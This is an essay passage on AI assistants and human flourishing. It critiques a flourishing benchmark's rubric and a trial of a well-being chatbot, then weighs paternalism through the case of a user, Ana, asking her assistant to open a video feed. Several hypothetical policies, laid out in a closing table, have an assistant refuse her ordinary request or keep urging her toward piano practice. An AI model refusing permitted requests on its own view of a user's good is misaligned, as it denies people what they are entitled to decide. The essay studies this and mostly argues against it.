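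The benchmark has seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, although VanderWeele treats a religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it.

The original version has 1,229 questions. About 69 per cent have fixed answers, many of them from existing exams for AI models, and the rest ask for advice, such as whether to save money or pay off debt. For the advice questions, a language model playing an expert in the relevant dimension answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each reply and adds up their weights. Experts in other dimensions also score the reply if they consider it relevant to theirs. Each dimension therefore has an objective score *O*, a subjective score *S* and a "tangential"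 score *T*, which combine as

dimension score = (*O* × *S* × *T*)^(1/3)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product. Geometric means make it hard for strength in one area to compensate for weakness in another. On faith, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25, which have a geometric mean of 43 and an ordinary average of 47.

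Of the 28 models in the 2025 test, o3 did best with 72 overall, and the average was 60. None came near the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Average scores by dimension ranged from 81 for finances to 35 for faith. The choice of dimensions matters a good deal, since o3 would have scored 78 if faith were excluded.

Some of the results reflect the design of the test more than flourishing. The fixed-answer questions on character ask which of two short scenarios describes something clearly wrong, with four possible answers. GPT-4o mini got 6 per cent right, when guessing would get about 25. It scored 85 for its advice about character, so the question format may explain the low score. Hilliard and colleagues also divide each rubric total by 32.5, but the positive weights they list add up to only 30.25. With those weights, perfect advice would score 93, barely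 above the target.

The rubric also rewards replies for influencing the user. A reply earns a quarter of a point for being persuasive and a full point for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with the dimension. It earns 12 points if it refers to the dimension's principles and follows at least three-quarters of them. It earns another point for encouraging introspection, but no criterion covers whether the user wanted advice on the subject. If Ana asked for the feed and the assistant just opened it, a judge might credit the reply only for being concise and actionable, which would earn it half a point out of 32.5, or less than 2 out of 100.

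A later version from Gloo shows how much the scores depend on which account of the good is used. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, tested 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions and scored the answers by general criteria, then by Christian ones. The average score fell from 78 to 61, with a drop of only 5 points for health but 31 for faith.

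In one example from Skytland and colleagues, a user struggles to forgive a friend. Advice to let go of resentment for one's own healing does well under the general criteria but poorly under the Christian ones, where a reply that grounds forgiveness in Scripture does better. In another, a user has a successful career but feels empty. A reply that treats purpose as something people work out for themselves loses marks under the Christian criteria. That view of purpose is close to the "user-authored" flourishing that *Positive Alignment* recommends. Skytland and colleagues present the scores as measures of fit with a particular outlook, not absolute correctness.

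Both versions measure the content of answers, so a model could score well by giving advice that nobody takes. Hilliard and colleagues say that a study would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish because of a model's advice.

### Measuring natural strengths

The benchmark has no dimension for developing one's abilities, so a perfectionist who wanted to measure them would need another tool, such as a strengths inventory from psychology. The best known, the VIA Inventory of Strengths, grew out of work that Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published in 2004. People rate how well statements describe them and receive a ranking of 24 character strengths, such as curiosity, kindness and perseverance. The top few are called their "signature strengths". Gallup sells a similar questionnaire, CliftonStrengths, which ranks 34 themes and is popular with employers.

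These inventories rely on the assumptions that people can describe themselves accurately, that the traits are fairly stable, and that every trait on the list is worth having. Because the ranking compares a person's strengths only with one another, everyone has signature strengths, even someone who is below average on all 24. People's self-descriptions also mix what they are like with what they admire. If Ana rates herself highly for perseverance, her rating may reflect how much she values perseverance more than how much she perseveres.

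A more basic limitation is that the VIA measures character strengths, which Seligman himself distinguishes from talents such as perfect pitch. It might show that Ana appreciates beauty, but not that she learns a fugue in half the usual time.

Researchers have tested whether using these strengths makes people happier. In a 2005 randomised trial by Seligman and colleagues, people who used a top strength in a new way every day for a week were happier and less depressed six months later than people who had written about early memories. Myriam Mongrain and Tracy Anselmo-Matthews repeated the exercise in 2012 but compared it with writing about *positive* early memories. Both groups became happier, so thinking well of oneself may matter more than using a strength. In a 2019 meta-analysis of such exercises, Nicola Schutte and John Malouff found average improvements of 0.32 standard deviations in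 happiness, 0.42 in life satisfaction and 0.21 in depression. An effect of 0.32 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile.

These results are useful to anyone who wants to feel better, but the trials test strengths as a means to happiness. A perfectionist values exercising strengths for its own sake, so these trials don't confirm perfectionism, and a trial that found no effect on happiness wouldn't refute it.

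Measuring a talent requires testing performance. *Positive Alignment* suggests judging an assistant by whether it helps users complete a task while building their skill to do it alone. One assistant might write the fingering over every bar, so that Ana learns a piece in four evenings but needs eight to learn the next one without help. Another might give only hints, so that she takes six evenings to learn the first piece and five to learn the next one alone. A developer would choose the first assistant if they counted finished pieces, but the second if they tested Ana alone afterwards.

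Even this test finds only the talents that someone thought to look for. It would miss any talent Ana has for languages, because nobody has tried her at them. A developer who rewarded measurable progress would also favour pursuits with grades and levels over ones like friendship, where progress is hard to measure.

### A trial of a strengths-based app

Unlike the benchmark, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people over time. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at two American universities and a community college to use a well-being app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app centres on a chatbot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o models, that asks about the user's mood and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least two days a week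 for six weeks.

By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging improved more. Their mindfulness and flourishing scores stayed steady while the other group's fell, though the standardised effects on these trends were small, at 0.04 to 0.05. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

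Three of the six authors have ties to the company that makes Flourish. Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for it and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises it and owns shares in it. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, which makes selective reporting easier to detect.

The Flourish trial's design gives more reason to doubt its results than the authors' interests do. Students on the waiting list knew they had received nothing, and those with the app may have felt better because someone was offering them support. In the British advice trial, where the control group also talked to a chatbot, there was no lasting difference in well-being. Most of the significant results in the Flourish trial had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and few would remain significant after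 a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Only 43 per cent of the students who received the app met the recommended minimum throughout.

Cachia and colleagues use "strengths-based" to mean building resilience, connection and purpose instead of treating symptoms. The app didn't identify what each student was good at, and nobody tested whether students became better at anything. The trial is modest evidence that an AI product can improve how students feel, but it leaves the perfectionist's question open.

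### The objection from paternalism

Even an assistant with a perfect test of Ana's talents would face the objection of paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. Part of the objection is that the assistant may be wrong. It has a record of what Ana clicks on and what she told it on Sunday, but that record may not show that she has spent the day at a funeral.

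Error is costlier than it looks, because people usually dislike being overruled. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant is right when it disagrees with Ana, *g* the benefit to her of overriding her if it is right, *l* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost to her of being overruled in either case. On average, overriding her does more good than harm only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l* + *c*

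If *g* and *l* are both 1 and *c* is 0.4, *p* has to exceed 0.7. An assistant that is right 65 per cent of the time is a better judge than Ana in these disagreements, but she is still better off if it leaves her alone. Under a strict endorsement constraint, an evening forced on her has zero benefit, so no degree of accuracy would be enough to justify forcing it. An assistant's mistakes can also affect far more people than a friend's. A popular assistant that believes rest is laziness could mislead millions of people in the same direction, rather than the few a friend would mislead.

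People also disagree about what is good, as the gap between general and Christian scores illustrates. *Positive Alignment* adds that Buddhist traditions see flourishing as freedom from craving, and a desire to excel at the piano might count as craving. The paper proposes letting communities adapt AI models to their own values instead of building one company's values into all of them. This helps protect communities from developers, but it does less to protect members from their own communities. For example, if Ana's parents configured the family's assistant to reflect their values, it might push her towards the piano.

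Even if the assistant were certain and everyone agreed with it, many people would still think it wrong to override a competent adult about her own evening. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them. He allowed that a passer-by could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because that person does not want to fall into the river. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which models how AI systems help or fail people, similarly describes justified paternalism as making sure that a person chooses in line with their own goals and values. The paper considers such cases rare and warns against concluding that developers should build paternalistic systems.

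The feed differs from the unsafe bridge because Ana knows what the feed is like, little is at stake on any one evening, and there is plenty of time to warn her.

Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because the company behind the feed has already set the next clip to play automatically. If Ana's assistant never considers what is good for her, it leaves her to systems built to make money for someone else. A doctor or lawyer offers their own judgement as well as following instructions, and the client still decides. The objection rules out taking the decision away from Ana, but the assistant can still offer advice, which she may well want.

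### Options, vetoes and the capacity to choose

An objectivist can accept this and treat objective goods as things to offer. The capability approach, which Gabriel draws on, is concerned with whether people are really able to be healthy or educated or to make music, and they may decline. An assistant could make sure that Ana has a tuned piano, a suitable piece and a free hour, then let her decide whether to play. This answers most of the objection, but the way an assistant makes an offer can still interfere with her choice. Mentioning the fugue once is only an offer, but mentioning it every ten minutes is nagging, and burying the feed under six menus nearly makes the choice for her.

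Endorsement could also act as a veto, so that the system promotes only goods the person accepts. This works only if the veto covers the method as well as the good. Ana endorses playing the piano, but she hasn't endorsed having her phone refuse to open an app. If the system checks only whether she endorses the piano, it could treat almost any way of getting her to play as approved. Her actual refusal should also be enough to stop the system, even if it predicts that a wiser Ana would agree. If that prediction could override her refusal, the veto wouldn't protect her when the system's judgment differs from hers.

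Or the system could aim at a narrower good, Ana's capacity to choose. It would give her accurate information, keep her options open and warn her if a habit was becoming hard to break. This is still an objective good, and someone who would happily live under another person's direction might reject it. But people with very different ideas of a good life can accept it, since each needs this capacity to pursue their own. However, this aim rarely helps the system decide between everyday activities. Ana can watch the feed tonight and be just as free to choose tomorrow, so a system with only this aim has no reason to prefer the piano to the feed.

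### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should aim to meet the normative standards of their social roles, rather than aim at anyone's good or preferences. In their view, everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria specific to that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They expect many systems with different standards, rather than one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

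Human roles already work like this. A piano teacher can insist on scales because the pupil came for lessons, but a librarian would be overstepping if they withheld a thriller until the reader had finished some Tolstoy. Neither needs a theory of well-being to know what the job permits. Role norms can therefore deal with disagreement about what is good for people better than a flourishing score can. They also explain why the same remark about practice is welcome from one source and intrusive from another.

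The proposal depends heavily on how the norms are negotiated. Teachers and librarians have had centuries to work out their norms, whereas general-purpose AI assistants are new and do parts of many jobs. The company that runs the feed also has a stake, and it may bargain harder than Ana. An agreed norm can still be paternalistic if most people want assistants to improve their neighbours. Rather than adding up preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for terms that each person could accept. That would give Ana some protection from a majority if objections like hers count.

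### When Ana asks for the feed

On Wednesday evening, Ana asks her assistant to open the feed. She knows what the feed is like and is in no danger. The policies differ in how the assistant would respond, and under some of them the response depends on whether she only said on Sunday that she wished she had played more or also asked the assistant to help her practise.

| Policy | If she only made the remark | If she also asked for help |
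|---|---|---|
| Promote her objective good | Refuses and suggests the fugue | Refuses and suggests the fugue |
| Avoid harming her | Opens the feed | Opens the feed |
| Maximise the benchmark's rubric | Urges her to do something more worthwhile | Urges her to practise |
| Consented guidance | Opens the feed | Reminds her of her request, then lets her decide |
| Offer objective goods as options | Mentions the fugue once and opens the feed | Mentions the fugue once and opens the feed |
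| Endorsement as a veto | Opens the feed, since she has not endorsed being refused it | Gives the help she accepted and no more |
| Protect her capacity to choose | Opens the feed and offers to turn off autoplay | Opens the feed and offers to turn off autoplay |
| Norms for its role | Opens the feed if it is a general assistant | Reminds her first if she has made it her practice coach |

The first row assumes that the assistant counts only the development of her talent. A perfectionist who also valued friendship and rest might have the assistant open the feed on some evenings. One who thought refusals would put her off music altogether might have it open the feed on most evenings, but the assistant would then be yielding to her as a tactic, and would stop when it found a better one.

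If Ana had given up the piano after careful thought, the assistant would stop mentioning it under most of the other policies. An assistant that offers objective goods might still bring it up occasionally, in case she changed her mind. An assistant following the policy in the first row would keep refusing her the feed.

The case is harder if she told the assistant on Sunday not to open the feed until she had practised for half an hour, and on Wednesday she tells it to open the feed anyway. Keeping to the rule is not straightforwardly paternalistic, because she made it herself, much like people who set binding limits on their own screen time. But she is also the one asking now, and she may know something she didn't know on Sunday. The assistant could have asked her on Sunday how she wanted to be able to cancel the rule. If she had chosen a ten-minute wait, a passing impulse would have time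 to fade, and she could still watch the feed on the evening of the funeral.
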